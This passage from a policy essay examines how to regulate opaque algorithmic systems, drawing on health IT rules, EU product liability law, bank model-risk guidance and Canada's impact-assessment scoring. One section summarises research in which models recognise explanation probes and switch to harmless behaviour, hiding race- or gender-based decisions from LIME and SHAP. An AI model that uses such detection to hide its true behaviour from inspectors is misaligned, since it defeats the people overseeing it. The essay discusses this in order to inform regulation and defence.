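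In December 2025 ONC proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would abolish these requirements, often called "model cards". According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*, the agency cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The proposal would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. According to Vaidya's *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026), the final version, released in October 2026, removes 14 and revises seven, but it still eliminates the model cards.

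ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) takes effect 60 days after publication, in late December, with a few changes following on 1 January 2027. The model cards will have lasted about two years. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports savings of $1.55 billion, but that figure covers the whole rule, so it does not show what the model cards cost. The complaint about utility is hard to assess after so short a trial, but the weakness it describes is real, since a duty to make facts available achieves little if nobody looks at them.

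### Opacity in court

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive responds to opacity by making it easier for an injured person to win a case against the maker of a complex product, rather than by requiring a document before sale. Under the directive, manufacturers, including software developers, must pay for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. The claimant must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but proving a defect in a neural network could take experts and data that a patient does not have.

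Under Article 10(4), a court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if two conditions hold. First, the claimant must face excessive difficulties in proving them, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity, even after the manufacturer has disclosed evidence. Second, the claimant must show that the defect or the link is likely. The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption. According to the directive's preamble, a claimant in an AI case does not have to explain what about the system makes the proof so difficult.

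These provisions apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Suppose a triage tool sold after that date sends a man with a stroke to the back of the queue, and the delay disables him. If his lawyers show that the ranking was likely defective and that they cannot reasonably prove the defect, the developer has to prove that the ranking was not defective. That will be hard for a company whose engineers do not know why the network ranked him so low.

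Apart from insurance, the developer pays nothing extra until someone is hurt, but a lawsuit can then cost far more than a technical file. Article 9 also lets a court order the developer to disclose evidence in an understandable form once the claimant has presented a plausible case. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product is defective. A developer might comply superficially by handing over thousands of pages and a post-hoc explanation, then arguing that the claimant no longer faces excessive difficulty. This would be riskier than padding a form for a regulator, because the claimant's lawyers have a strong incentive to expose it.

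The directive's scope also depends on the stakes. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss, or discrimination on its own, so it does not help someone who loses a job or a loan because of an inscrutable model.

### The case for judging by results

A serious objection to opacity rules is that understanding may be the wrong thing to require. The philosopher Alex John London argued this in a 2019 article, *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and researchers are still unsure why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. Doctors rely on these drugs because patients who take them do better. Many treatments with a convincing rationale have turned out to be useless or harmful. London concludes that regulators should ask for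 evidence that a system is accurate and reliable at a specific task, and restrict it to that task. He thinks they should not prefer a less accurate model because doctors can understand it.

London's argument is strongest against a rule that would make patients accept a less accurate diagnosis to get an interpretable one. Rudin's ban largely avoids this objection, because it applies only where an interpretable model is equally accurate. The Cures Act does not impose such a rule either, since an opaque product can still reach the market as a device.

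Comparing software to drugs also makes software look more reliable than it is, because a tablet's chemistry is the same in every hospital, while a model's inputs change with the equipment and the patients. Rudin cites a network that had learned to detect the word "portable" on X-ray images, which indicated the type of machine but nothing about the patient's lungs. Tests at hospitals that used portable machines in the same way could have made the network look accurate. Someone who could see how it made its predictions would have known that it might fail elsewhere.

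Good average results also do not help a person whose own record contains a mistake. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73). A defendant can check three rules against his own record, but he cannot tell whether a typing error in a COMPAS form changed his score. Outside medicine, outcome data may also be missing. A bank that rejects an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid, so it cannot fully test its model against outcomes.

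London's argument does support defenders of risk tiers when they say that readable systems can still be wrong. Regulators should therefore ask for evidence of how well a system performs wherever the stakes are high, even if the model is simple.

### Certifying a black box without opening it

If results are what matter, a regulator might not need to see inside a model. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a certificate based on this principle, borrowing from aviation. A public authority sets the highest acceptable probability of failure and the range of conditions in which the system must work. A statistical tool then estimates the failure rate from the system's outputs and calculates an upper bound for it. The system passes only if that bound is no higher than the authority's limit.

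The tool takes an input that the network classifies correctly, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many copies slightly altered by glare or noise. For each copy, it records the network's confidence in the most likely wrong answer. It uses the spread of these values to estimate how often the network would misclassify altered copies, then repeats the process for many inputs and averages the results. On small networks where an exact calculation was possible, the estimates were within 1% of the true values and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours.

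The number of photographs needed comes from a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality:

n ≥ ln(1/α) ÷ 2t²

Here n is the number of photographs, t is the margin of error, and α is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. For 99% confidence and a margin of one percentage point, n is about 23,000, which is feasible. But Levy and Perl's example is an emergency braking system that uses aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. A margin of one in a billion would take about 2 × 10¹⁸ photographs, so this formula could not support such a certificate in practice. They present the example as a proof of concept and leave certification of a deployed system to future work.

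The certificate also measures something narrower than London wants. The test starts from inputs that the network already gets right and checks whether small changes make its answers wrong, so it does not count the cases that the network gets wrong from the start. A triage tool could pass even if it consistently ranked older women with heart attacks too low. A clinical trial that followed patients would be more likely to catch the problem.

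Levy and Perl do not offer their method as a substitute for transparency, and they exclude explainability and fairness from its scope. The method could help regulators by giving them a number to check where the EU AI Act now requires a description of a process, but a rejected applicant would still need another law to get reasons for the decision.

### The four example systems

The table shows how three of these approaches apply to the example systems, assuming that a pure opacity rule would name the people affected as its audience and that the welfare agency publishes its formula in a form claimants can follow.

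| System | Pure opacity rule | Rudin's ban | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting-room spreadsheet | Light duty | Does not apply | No damage of a kind it covers |
| Music recommender | Heavy duty | Does not apply | No damage of a kind it covers |
| Welfare points formula | Light duty | Already complies | Refused benefit is a purely financial loss |
| Hospital triage tool | Heavy duty | Banned if an equally accurate interpretable model exists | Injured patient may get an easier burden of proof |

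A transparency rule based only on opacity would be expensive. For example, the recommender's provider would have to produce a full technical file for a low-stakes product. Rudin's ban avoids this problem because it does not cover low-stakes systems.

The welfare formula has the opposite problem, because a light duty would leave the points it assigns and the agency's income records unchecked. The rule at least discourages secrecy, since the heavy duty would apply if the agency stopped publishing the formula.

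American law would treat the triage tool as a device because its decisions are urgent, whatever its developer disclosed. Whether Rudin's ban applied would depend largely on the tool's inputs. If the tool uses age, pulse and blood pressure, an equally accurate points score may well exist, since doctors already use hundreds of such scores. If it also uses nurses' free-text notes, such a score is less likely to exist. Under a pure opacity rule, a hospital that switched to a points score would move from the heavy tier to the light one. Nurses could then check each ranking by hand, but the developer might no longer have to show that the score puts the sickest patients first.

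## Measuring opacity, and how the measure can be cheated

A rule that ties transparency duties to opacity needs a test that assigns each system to a tier. Different inspectors should get the same result from the test, and a provider should not be able to pass it with a system that nobody understands. Regulators could base the test on the model's type or size, how well people can predict its output, how well people say they understand it, or how closely a simpler model can imitate it. Each measure captures part of opacity, and a provider can cheat on any of them.

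### Type of model and size

The cheapest test is the type of model. A regulator could list linear formulas, decision trees and rule lists as clear, and treat neural networks as opaque. Bibal, Lognoul and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Legal Requirements on Explainability in Machine Learning*, matched types of model to the explanations that European law already requires from private companies. They found four levels:

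| What the company must explain | Example | Which models can comply |
|---|---|---|
| The main inputs | Online marketplaces that rank products | Interpretable models, and black boxes with importance scores |
| All inputs | Belgian insurers that sort customers into groups | Interpretable models, with difficulty if there are very many inputs |
| How the inputs combine in a decision | Fully automated decisions about people | Interpretable models, and black boxes with a post-hoc explanation |
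| The whole model | Algorithmic trading, if a regulator asks | Interpretable models only |

The type of model shows whether anyone could follow the calculation in principle, but a decision tree with 10,000 branches is the same type as one with five. A provider could also hide a complex model behind a simple one. For example, a neural network could turn a patient's notes into a single "severity score", and a three-line points formula could then combine that score with age and pulse. The provider could truthfully call the last step a points formula. To prevent this, the test would have to cover every step between the raw data and the output.

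Counting parameters or rules identifies the oversized tree as opaque, and Rudin's search for short rule lists uses such a count. But the count depends on how the provider writes the model down, since two rules joined by "or" can be counted as one. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces all the model's outputs, avoids this problem. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, builds a theory of explanation on this measure, but no procedure can calculate it for every model, so in practice a regulator would have to count the parameters or rules as the provider wrote them.

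### Whether people can predict the output

Simulatability is how well people can predict a system's outputs. It comes closest to the definition of opacity because it tests an actual audience. *ConSim* (2025) divides such a test into three phases. Participants first learn what the task is, then see examples with the system's outputs, and finally predict the outputs for new cases. Their score is the share of predictions they get right.

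*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. In the first experiment, some participants used a model with two inputs, bathrooms and floor area, and others used one with eight. Within each group, some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. Both models gave the same rounded prediction for almost every apartment, so any difference in participants' behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

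People who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its advice no more closely than people with the eight-input black box. They would have done better to follow it, because the model was more accurate on average than they were.

The researchers also included apartments that the model was bound to overprice. Its formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one. In three of the four experiments, people who saw the formula corrected the price less than people who did not, even though they could see how much each bathroom added.

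| Experiment | People | Set-up | Did people who saw the formula correct the price less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People priced every apartment before seeing the model | No difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half saw a warning about unusual layouts | Yes without the warning, no clear difference with it |

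The likely explanation is information overload. A screen full of numbers distracts people from the odd layout, and a warning or an earlier look at the apartment brings their attention back to it. A system can therefore pass a regulator's simulatability test and still leave its users worse at catching mistakes.

The experiments also count against judging opacity by type of model. In the first two, people who saw the eight-input formula were the worst at predicting the model's output, even though a linear formula would be on any regulator's list of clear types. The participants were members of the public doing one task, so doctors or loan officers might do better. Seeing the formula also helped the researchers, who used its large weight on bathrooms to design the misleading apartments. An inspector with time to study a clear model could find its weak points in the same way.

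Later work has found further gaps between prediction and understanding. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify line charts. Highlighting was meant to show which part of each line the AI had used, and its overlap with the part actually used was 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. People predicted less accurately at 70% and 55% than at 100%, while the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlighting, only some participants did much better than chance. Some who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

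A provider could raise its score by choosing easy cases. If a triage tool marks 95% of patients as non-urgent, a nurse who always answers "non-urgent" scores 95% without understanding the tool. The regulator should therefore choose the cases and include enough urgent ones.

Testing people is also slow, and each new system needs new participants. Researchers have begun to use language models instead, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these can make predictions without using the explanation. A language model that knows some medicine might guess the triage tool's rankings without the explanation, which would make the tool look clear. One safeguard is to measure how much the explanation improves the predictions. The experiments in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) do this with both people and language models.

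### Asking for a rating

A regulator could ask an expert, or the people who use a system, to rate how understandable it is. This is quick, and an expert can consider things that a count misses, such as whether the inputs have a familiar meaning. But people are poor judges of their own understanding. In the line-chart experiment, participants' ratings matched their ability to predict the AI only when the highlighting was fully correct, and a regulator would most need the ratings when an explanation is partly wrong. Trained experts may be more reliable, though a provider that chooses and pays the expert can look for one who gives generous ratings.

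People also rate explanations more highly when they are persuasive. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) compares explanations of AI decisions with the reasons that judges and officials give. Having to give reasons can make a judge decide more carefully, but it doesn't have this effect on a model. The paper concludes that explaining an AI decision to the person affected mainly strengthens the decision maker's authority. This may be too pessimistic, since an explanation can also help an applicant find and correct a wrong income figure. The paper's argument is still a good reason not to measure opacity by whether people find an explanation satisfying.

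### The accuracy of a simpler stand-in

Another test is to train a simple model to imitate the opaque one and measure how often they agree. If ten rules reproduce 99% of a triage tool's decisions, a regulator might treat the tool as almost as clear as the rules. The agreement rate takes little computation to calculate, and it measures how much of the system's behaviour fits into a short description. But in a hospital with 100,000 emergency patients a year, the rules would fail to match the tool's decisions for 1,000 of them, and these could include most of the patients with rare conditions.

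LIME and SHAP, two popular methods of post-hoc explanation, build a stand-in for one decision at a time. They make many altered copies of a person's record, run them through the model, and look for the simple formula g that minimises

Σ [f(x′) − g(x′)]² × π(x′) + Ω(g)

Here x′ is an altered copy, f(x′) is the model's output for it, π(x′) is its weight, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. LIME gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, while SHAP takes its weights from game theory. Both methods produce a score for each input, such as a large negative score for low income.

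These scores are easy to read, which can make the model seem simpler than it is. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who uses SHAP with a model that predicts heart disease. The age scores are higher for older patients, so the doctor wrongly concludes that the model would predict a higher risk for one patient if he were older, when its prediction for him falls with age. Changing the age can also change the scores of other inputs, such as chest pain during exercise, and a chart of the age scores does not show this.

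A provider can also mislead these methods on purpose. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) shows that a program can learn to recognise the altered copies because they often look unlike real people. The researchers built models that decided real cases purely by race or gender but used a harmless input whenever they detected a copy. LIME and SHAP produced innocent-looking explanations for these models on data about American defendants, American communities and German loan applicants.

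The attack is designed for a regulator who can only query the model. An inspector who read the code would find the switch, and one who compared real outcomes by race would find the discrimination without any explanation method. Researchers have since worked on defences, including *SHLIME* (2025). The attack is still a good reason not to accept a provider's post-hoc explanation as the only evidence of how its model works.

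### Explanations that change when the model is retrained

Even an honest provider can get explanations that depend on chance. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when equally good models put two inputs in opposite orders, no ranking of a model's inputs can be at once faithful (it follows their importance in the model), stable (it stays the same after retraining) and complete (it has no ties). This can happen when the two inputs are correlated and about equally useful.

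Suppose a bank trains a credit model twice on the same data, changing only the random choices made during training. Income and the ratio of debt to income are closely correlated, so the model can rely mainly on either. The importance scores here are invented:

| | Income | Debt ratio | Faithful ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training run | 0.4 | 0.3 | Income first |
| Second training run | 0.3 | 0.4 | Debt ratio first |

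A complete ranking has to put one input first, for instance income. If the ranking is stable, income stays first after the second run. But a faithful ranking of the model from that run would put the debt ratio first, so the ranking cannot have all three properties. The same argument works if the bank starts with the debt ratio.

Caraker and colleagues estimated how much this could matter by simulating a lender with 25 models and 10,000 applications. Of the 6,602 applicants refused, 43.2% got a different main reason for refusal depending on which model the lender used. The simulation included five correlated kinds of income, which made such differences likely. In real data on 32,581 loans from Lending Club, an American lender, the correlated inputs differed enough in importance that the rankings did not change.

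An unstable ranking can still correctly describe the model that refused an applicant. But a provider could train 25 equally accurate models and submit the one with the most acceptable ranking. For example, if postcode reveals race and is correlated with income, the provider could choose a model in which income ranks first.

The proposed remedy is to average the scores over at least 25 models and report a tie where the inputs are interchangeable. A refused applicant would then learn that income and debt ratio were jointly the main reasons. The averaged explanation is more stable, but it describes what the training process tends to produce and could be wrong about the one model that made the decision.

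### The error a short explanation must leave

A short explanation of a complex model must also be wrong about some cases. Rao proves this using Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose an explanation is much shorter than the shortest program that reproduces the model. If it gave the right output for every input, it would be a shorter program that reproduces the model, which is a contradiction. A points formula avoids the problem because it can serve as its own explanation, but a one-page summary of a large neural network generally cannot avoid it.

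The theorem shows that the summary will get some cases wrong, but not how many, so the error rate could be one in a billion or one in three. It therefore rules out a legal duty to explain a complex model both briefly and perfectly, but a good short explanation may still exist. Rao also shows that an explanation can be much shorter if it only has to be accurate for one case and others close to it. This favours explaining single decisions over summarising a whole system, as long as the explanation states how far it applies.

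Rao suggests that regulators limit the length and error of explanations, allowing less error as risk rises. A music service could summarise its recommender loosely, while a hospital would need a summary of its triage tool that is almost always right. If no short summary is accurate enough, the hospital would have to use a simpler model or the regulator would have to accept a longer explanation. The paper presents this as a theorem, but the proof assumes that riskier uses need more accurate explanations, so it adds little support for that view. The idea is still useful to a drafter because the regulator could measure opacity by the error that remains in a short explanation, and use risk to decide how much error to allow.

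### Explanation cards

Günther and colleagues propose that providers attach a card to each explanation stating what the recipient can and cannot conclude from it. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account, and suggests that she raise the balance to $14,000. She saves $5,000 a year and applies again at 34. The explanation was true, but she may still be refused because the model might treat a 34-year-old differently, or even count a larger balance against her.

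A card would show her how far the advice holds. The advice on the sample card, which uses older German credit data, is to build up savings of 100 Deutschmarks. Any larger amount also works, provided the applicant does not open a checking account. Housing and other loans make no difference, but a change of job or in the number of dependants could lead to another refusal.

A second card, for the doctor using the heart disease model, plots the age scores for similar patients and the range of changes in the prediction when only age changes. If that range is wide, the doctor knows not to read the scores as the effect of age.

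The cards could help providers meet Article 13 of the EU AI Act and help deployers answer requests under Article 86. But nobody has yet tested whether they reduce misunderstandings, and each explanation method and use needs its own design. The sample loan card describes a decision tree, where the exact limits of the advice are fairly easy to find. Finding them could be much harder for a large neural network.

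A dishonest bank could also write a false card. The applicant sees one decision and cannot test the model on other cases, so she has to trust the bank or rely on an inspector. But the card makes specific claims, which an inspector with access to the model could check. For example, the inspector could raise the savings in the applicant's record, leave everything else the same, and see whether the model still approves the loan.

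### What an inspector can verify today

How much a regulator can verify depends mainly on access. An inspector who can only send queries can test individual claims but may see behaviour that real customers do not, as the attack on LIME and SHAP showed. Inspectors can run stronger checks once they have used the AI Act's powers to obtain the data and source code.

One such check is to retrain the model several times and see whether the ranking of its inputs changes. For any two inputs, the inspector calculates

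Z = |average difference in importance| ÷ (s ÷ √M)

where M is the number of models and s is the standard deviation of the difference between them. Caraker and colleagues treat a value below 1.96 as a warning that the order may be unstable. With five models trained on German credit data, Z was 0.64 for an applicant's job and telephone ownership, and the order of the two flipped 40% of the time. Five models are enough for a quick screen but not for a firm conclusion.

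A provider could pass this check by removing the randomness from training. In one test, 50 models trained this way gave identical rankings, but the instability returned when each model learned from a different 80% of the data. The inspector should therefore vary the data too. The check is quick for models that use tabular data, taking under two and a half minutes in a test with 500 inputs, but retraining a large language model would be far too expensive.

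| Provider's claim | What an inspector can do | What remains on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The model is a short points formula | Read the code, including the steps that prepare the inputs, and rerun past cases | The records of past cases are complete |
| Ten rules match the model in 99% of cases | Repeat the comparison on real cases, looking separately at rare ones | Future cases will be similar |
| Income matters more than postcode | Retrain on different samples of the data | The provider did not pick this model for its ranking |
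| Nurses can predict the tool's rankings | Test nurses on cases that the inspector chooses | Nurses do as well during a busy shift |

A drafter who needs an opacity test now will probably have to base it on the model's type and a limit on its size, because an inspector can check both by reading the code. The test would misclassify some systems, such as a short formula whose inputs mean nothing to its users. Tests with people would catch more of these errors, but they cost too much to run on every product.

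## Rules that count both, and rules that apply the same duty to all

A drafter can give opacity some weight without making a system's whole tier depend on it. Bank supervisors in several countries expect firms to rate each model on how much depends on it and how complex it is. The Canadian government adds up points for harm and for opacity when it assesses its own systems. American credit law imposes the same duty on lenders without requiring a measure of either. A lender that refuses an application owes the applicant specific reasons, whether it used a short points formula or a neural network. Accurate reasons are harder to find for the neural network, so opacity costs the lender money even though no regulator has tried to measure it.

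### Two ratings for each bank model

Banks use models to price loans, predict defaults and calculate how much capital they need. An error in a model can cause large losses, so supervisors expect a bank to list its models, document them and have independent staff test them. The documents are for those staff and the supervisor, and customers do not normally see them.

In the UK, the standard is the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23, 2023). Since May 2024, the authority has expected banks that use their own models to calculate capital requirements to rate every model for both materiality and complexity. Materiality is how much depends on the model. A bank judges it by size, such as the value of the loans or the number of customers the model covers, and by purpose, including the model's importance to business decisions and to the bank's solvency.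 Complexity covers the data, the method, how hard the model is to put into operation and how widely the bank uses it.

Opacity is an optional part of the complexity rating. Where necessary, especially for new techniques, a bank "may also consider" how interpretable and explainable a model is. The authority defines interpretability as how easy it is to predict what the model will do, which is close to the simulatability tests in the previous section. It defines explainability as how well people can understand the model's workings in non-technical terms. It expects models that do badly on either measure to carry more risk, but lets each bank decide when and how to rate opacity.

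The resulting tier determines how thoroughly and how often the bank tests the model, and an independent party has to reassess each rating. SS1/23 does not prescribe a way to combine the two ratings, so two banks could rate a model identically and still put it in different tiers. The ratings also overlap, because wide use raises a model's complexity rating and a large number of customers raises its materiality rating. A simple model that a bank uses widely can therefore score highly on both.

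On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US banking agencies jointly issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, which replaced SR 11-7 from 2011. The new guidance separates a model's inherent risk from its materiality. Inherent risk rises with the model's complexity and the number of assumptions it needs, and also depends on data quality. Materiality combines the model's purpose with its exposure, meaning how much business its output affects. The agencies judge inherent risk "in the context of" materiality.

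In practice, this means that complexity calls for more rigorous testing only if a model is material. If a bank uses a neural network to predict how many people will visit a branch, it can probably classify the model as immaterial. It may then need only to list the model, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material. If the bank uses the same kind of network to estimate how much money to set aside for bad loans, it should test the network more rigorously because it is both complex and material. Opacity also affects the choice of test. Where the theory behind a model is hard to evaluate, the guidance suggests measures of interpretability or comparisons with other models.

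SR 26-2 is a weak rule. Supervisors will not criticize a bank for ignoring it, although they can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor control of models. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They excluded generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own, because both are new and changing quickly. The guidance therefore counts complexity as a risk but leaves some of the most complex systems a bank can use to the bank's general risk management.

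The guidance also excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. Under the more flexible British approach, a bank should consider applying the relevant parts of SS1/23 to a rule-based method if it is complex and has a material effect on decisions. This seems better, because a large set of rules can be opaque too.

### Canada and Singapore

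From 1 May 2027, *Guideline E-23* from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) will have banks and insurers rate each model by its vulnerabilities and by how significant its effects are. The factors include complexity or autonomy, the reliability of the data and the effects on customers. The guideline covers AI, including generative AI, which the American guidance excludes.

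E-23 links the rating to documentation more directly than the other bank rules. A higher rating means more documentation, a more thorough review and approval by someone more senior. A firm can also impose requirements on a particular type of model beyond those set by the rating. This would let a bank require evidence about a neural network's explanations without moving every neural network into the top tier. During the consultation, firms asked for more guidance on explainability, and OSFI added some. The explainability a firm requires may now vary with the model's purpose, its autonomy and its effect on customers.

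The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed three measures in its consultation on AI guidelines: impact, complexity and reliance. As the law firm Hogan Lovells describes them, impact is the harm a failure could do to the company using the AI, its customers and others. Complexity depends on the technology, its application and the data. Reliance depends on how much autonomy the system has and how closely people oversee it. *WCS Consultation MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026), a summary by the consultancy Waystone, lists model opacity under complexity.

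ASIFMA (2026), an association of securities firms and banks in Asia, urged MAS not to make complexity a primary driver of the rating. It argued that risk comes from how a firm uses AI, how much the firm relies on it and what effect the AI could have. The association is right that a complex model with a trivial task does not need heavy controls. But its argument does not show that complexity is irrelevant once the task is important, since errors in a complex model are harder to find. Its members would also have to pay for the extra controls.

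MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that they cover all financial institutions and all AI technologies, and that firms may adapt their approach to their own risks. The requirements for oversight and risk management take effect a year later. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* gives October 2028 as the date for controls over each system's life cycle. Tan's *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026) reports that MAS also plans to consult in 2027 on extra guidance for agentic AI. Singapore has therefore included the newest systems, which the American agencies excluded, and left the details for later.

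A transparency law that borrows the idea of materiality from bank supervision would have to redefine it to put the people affected first. British and American supervisors are mainly concerned with harm to the bank. A model that wrongly refuses 300 small loans a year may be immaterial to a lender with billions on its books, yet each refusal could matter a great deal to the applicant. Canada and Singapore do include customers among the factors that determine materiality.

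### Canada's points system

Canadian federal departments have to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they put an automated decision system into use, and they must publish the result. The assessment is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* gives the maximum number of risk points in each area:

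| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

A department can earn up to 77 points for its answers about risk-reducing measures, which the tool counts separately. If it earns at least 80% of them, the tool takes 15% off the risk score. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the level. Up to 25% is Level I, 26% to 50% is Level II, 51% to 75% is Level III and anything higher is Level IV. Each level has its own requirements for peer review, explanations and human involvement.

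Opacity comes under "Algorithm". In the spring 2025 wording, reproduced in GCcollab's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), a department answers yes or no to whether the algorithm will be a trade secret and whether it will be "difficult to interpret or to explain". These questions match two of Burrell's sources of opacity, secrecy and complexity. The area also covers matters such as whether the system learns while in use and whether it considers protected characteristics. Even the area's full 15 points are less than 9% of the total. Since each level spans about 25%, opacity alone can move a system up a level only if its score is already close to the boundary.

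Kaye reports in *How Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* that the Secretariat sets the points for a question by judging how significant it is compared with the others. Some results are odd; an earlier version of the questionnaire added three points for a secret algorithm but four for drawing data from several sources.

A more serious flaw is that the instructions tell a department to choose the lowest-scoring option when it does not know the answer to a question. A department that buys a system and cannot find out whether anybody can explain its results therefore gets the same score as one with a perfectly clear system, even though not knowing is itself a sign of opacity. Giving unknown answers the highest score would remove this advantage and encourage departments to ask their suppliers.

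### One published score, recomputed

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a model for unemployment benefits. When new information arrives about an old claim, an officer must recalculate the benefit. This happens about 300,000 times a year, and during the pandemic the number passed 1.7 million. The department trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. It planned to close the cases where the model predicted no change so that officers could work on the others.

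The system scored 30 risk points. The version of the questionnaire that the department used appears to have had a maximum of 126, so the score was

30 ÷ 126 = 23.8%

This put the system in Level I, the lowest. The department earned 29 of 46 points for risk-reducing measures, or 63%, too few for the discount. It answered "no" when asked whether the algorithm would be secret and whether it would be hard to interpret or explain. Later in the form, it answered "no" when asked whether the system could produce reasons for its decisions.

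These answers do not strictly contradict each other, since staff may understand how a random forest works in general even if the software gives no reasons for a particular claim. But a claimant wants to know about the particular claim, and the votes of many trees are hard to summarise. "Yes" would have been at least as reasonable an answer to the question about difficulty. It would have added three points:

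33 ÷ 126 = 26.2%

The system would then have been in Level II. According to an assessment by Public Services and Procurement Canada, that level requires the department to consult an expert and publish the review or a summary, or else publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. The department must also give anyone it refuses a benefit or service an individual explanation that includes the main factors behind the decision. At Level I, a general explanation of common results is enough, and the department does not have to give notice that it uses the system.

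According to the assessment, the worst outcome is that the model predicts no change for someone who was due a higher benefit. Staff check a random sample of these cases, and an officer will redo the calculation if the claimant asks about the file. The missing notice matters because a claimant who does not know that a model closed the case has little reason to ask.

In another case, the same change would have made no difference. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* cover a hiring tool that the Secretariat wanted to try on its own applicants. The tool transcribes recorded interview answers and uses a language model to look for descriptions of useful behaviour at work. The Secretariat reported that the algorithm was a trade secret but not hard to explain. The tool earned 37 of 46 points for risk-reducing measures, or 80.4%, just enough to qualify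 for the discount.

| | Benefits model | Hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Risk points | 30 | 33 |
| Score after any discount | 30 | 28 |
| Share of 126 points | 23.8% | 22.2% |
| Published level | I | I |
| Level if also "difficult to explain" | II (33 points) | I (36 points, reduced to 31) |
| Level if unable to produce reasons | Already answered "no" | II (33 points, no discount) |

Without the discount, the hiring tool would have been in Level II. Two of its 37 points were for being able to produce reasons. Without them, it would have had 35 points, or 76%, and lost the discount. So saying that the tool could not give reasons would have changed its level, while calling it difficult to explain would not have. A department might not expect the answer about reasons to matter more, since it appears in the part of the form about risk-reducing measures.

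Both systems were close to a boundary. The system that Public Services and Procurement Canada assessed scored 54 points, reduced to 46, and would have stayed in Level II even with six more points for opacity. When opacity has a small weight in a sum, it affects only systems already near a boundary for other reasons. Two equally opaque systems can then have different duties because one exchanges data with another computer system.

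One clear advantage of the Canadian approach is that departments publish their answers, so outsiders can redo the calculations, as above, and dispute a particular answer. Kaye reports that an immigration lawyer, William Tao, learned from a document published with one assessment that travel history and country of origin affected how a government tool sorted applicants. He could not have learned this from a single published rating of "low".

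### Adding, multiplying or taking the higher score

Canada adds its points, but a regulator could also multiply the two scores or use the higher one. The choice matters most for systems that score high on one measure and low on the other. Suppose a regulator scores each of the four example systems from 1 to 5 for risk and from 1 to 5 for opacity. It puts systems with up to a third of the maximum combined score in a light tier, those with up to two-thirds in a middle tier, and the rest in a heavy tier.

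| System | Risk | Opacity | Sum (of 10) | Product (of 25) | Higher score (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting-room spreadsheet | 1 | 1 | 2, light | 1, light | 1, light |
| Music recommender | 1 | 5 | 6, middle | 5, light | 5, heavy |
| Welfare points formula | 5 | 1 | 6, middle | 5, light | 5, heavy |
| Hospital triage tool | 5 | 5 | 10, heavy | 25, heavy | 5, heavy |

All three methods put the recommender and the welfare formula in the same tier because they give a point of opacity the same weight as a point of risk. This is hard to defend, since the formula's mistakes do far more harm.

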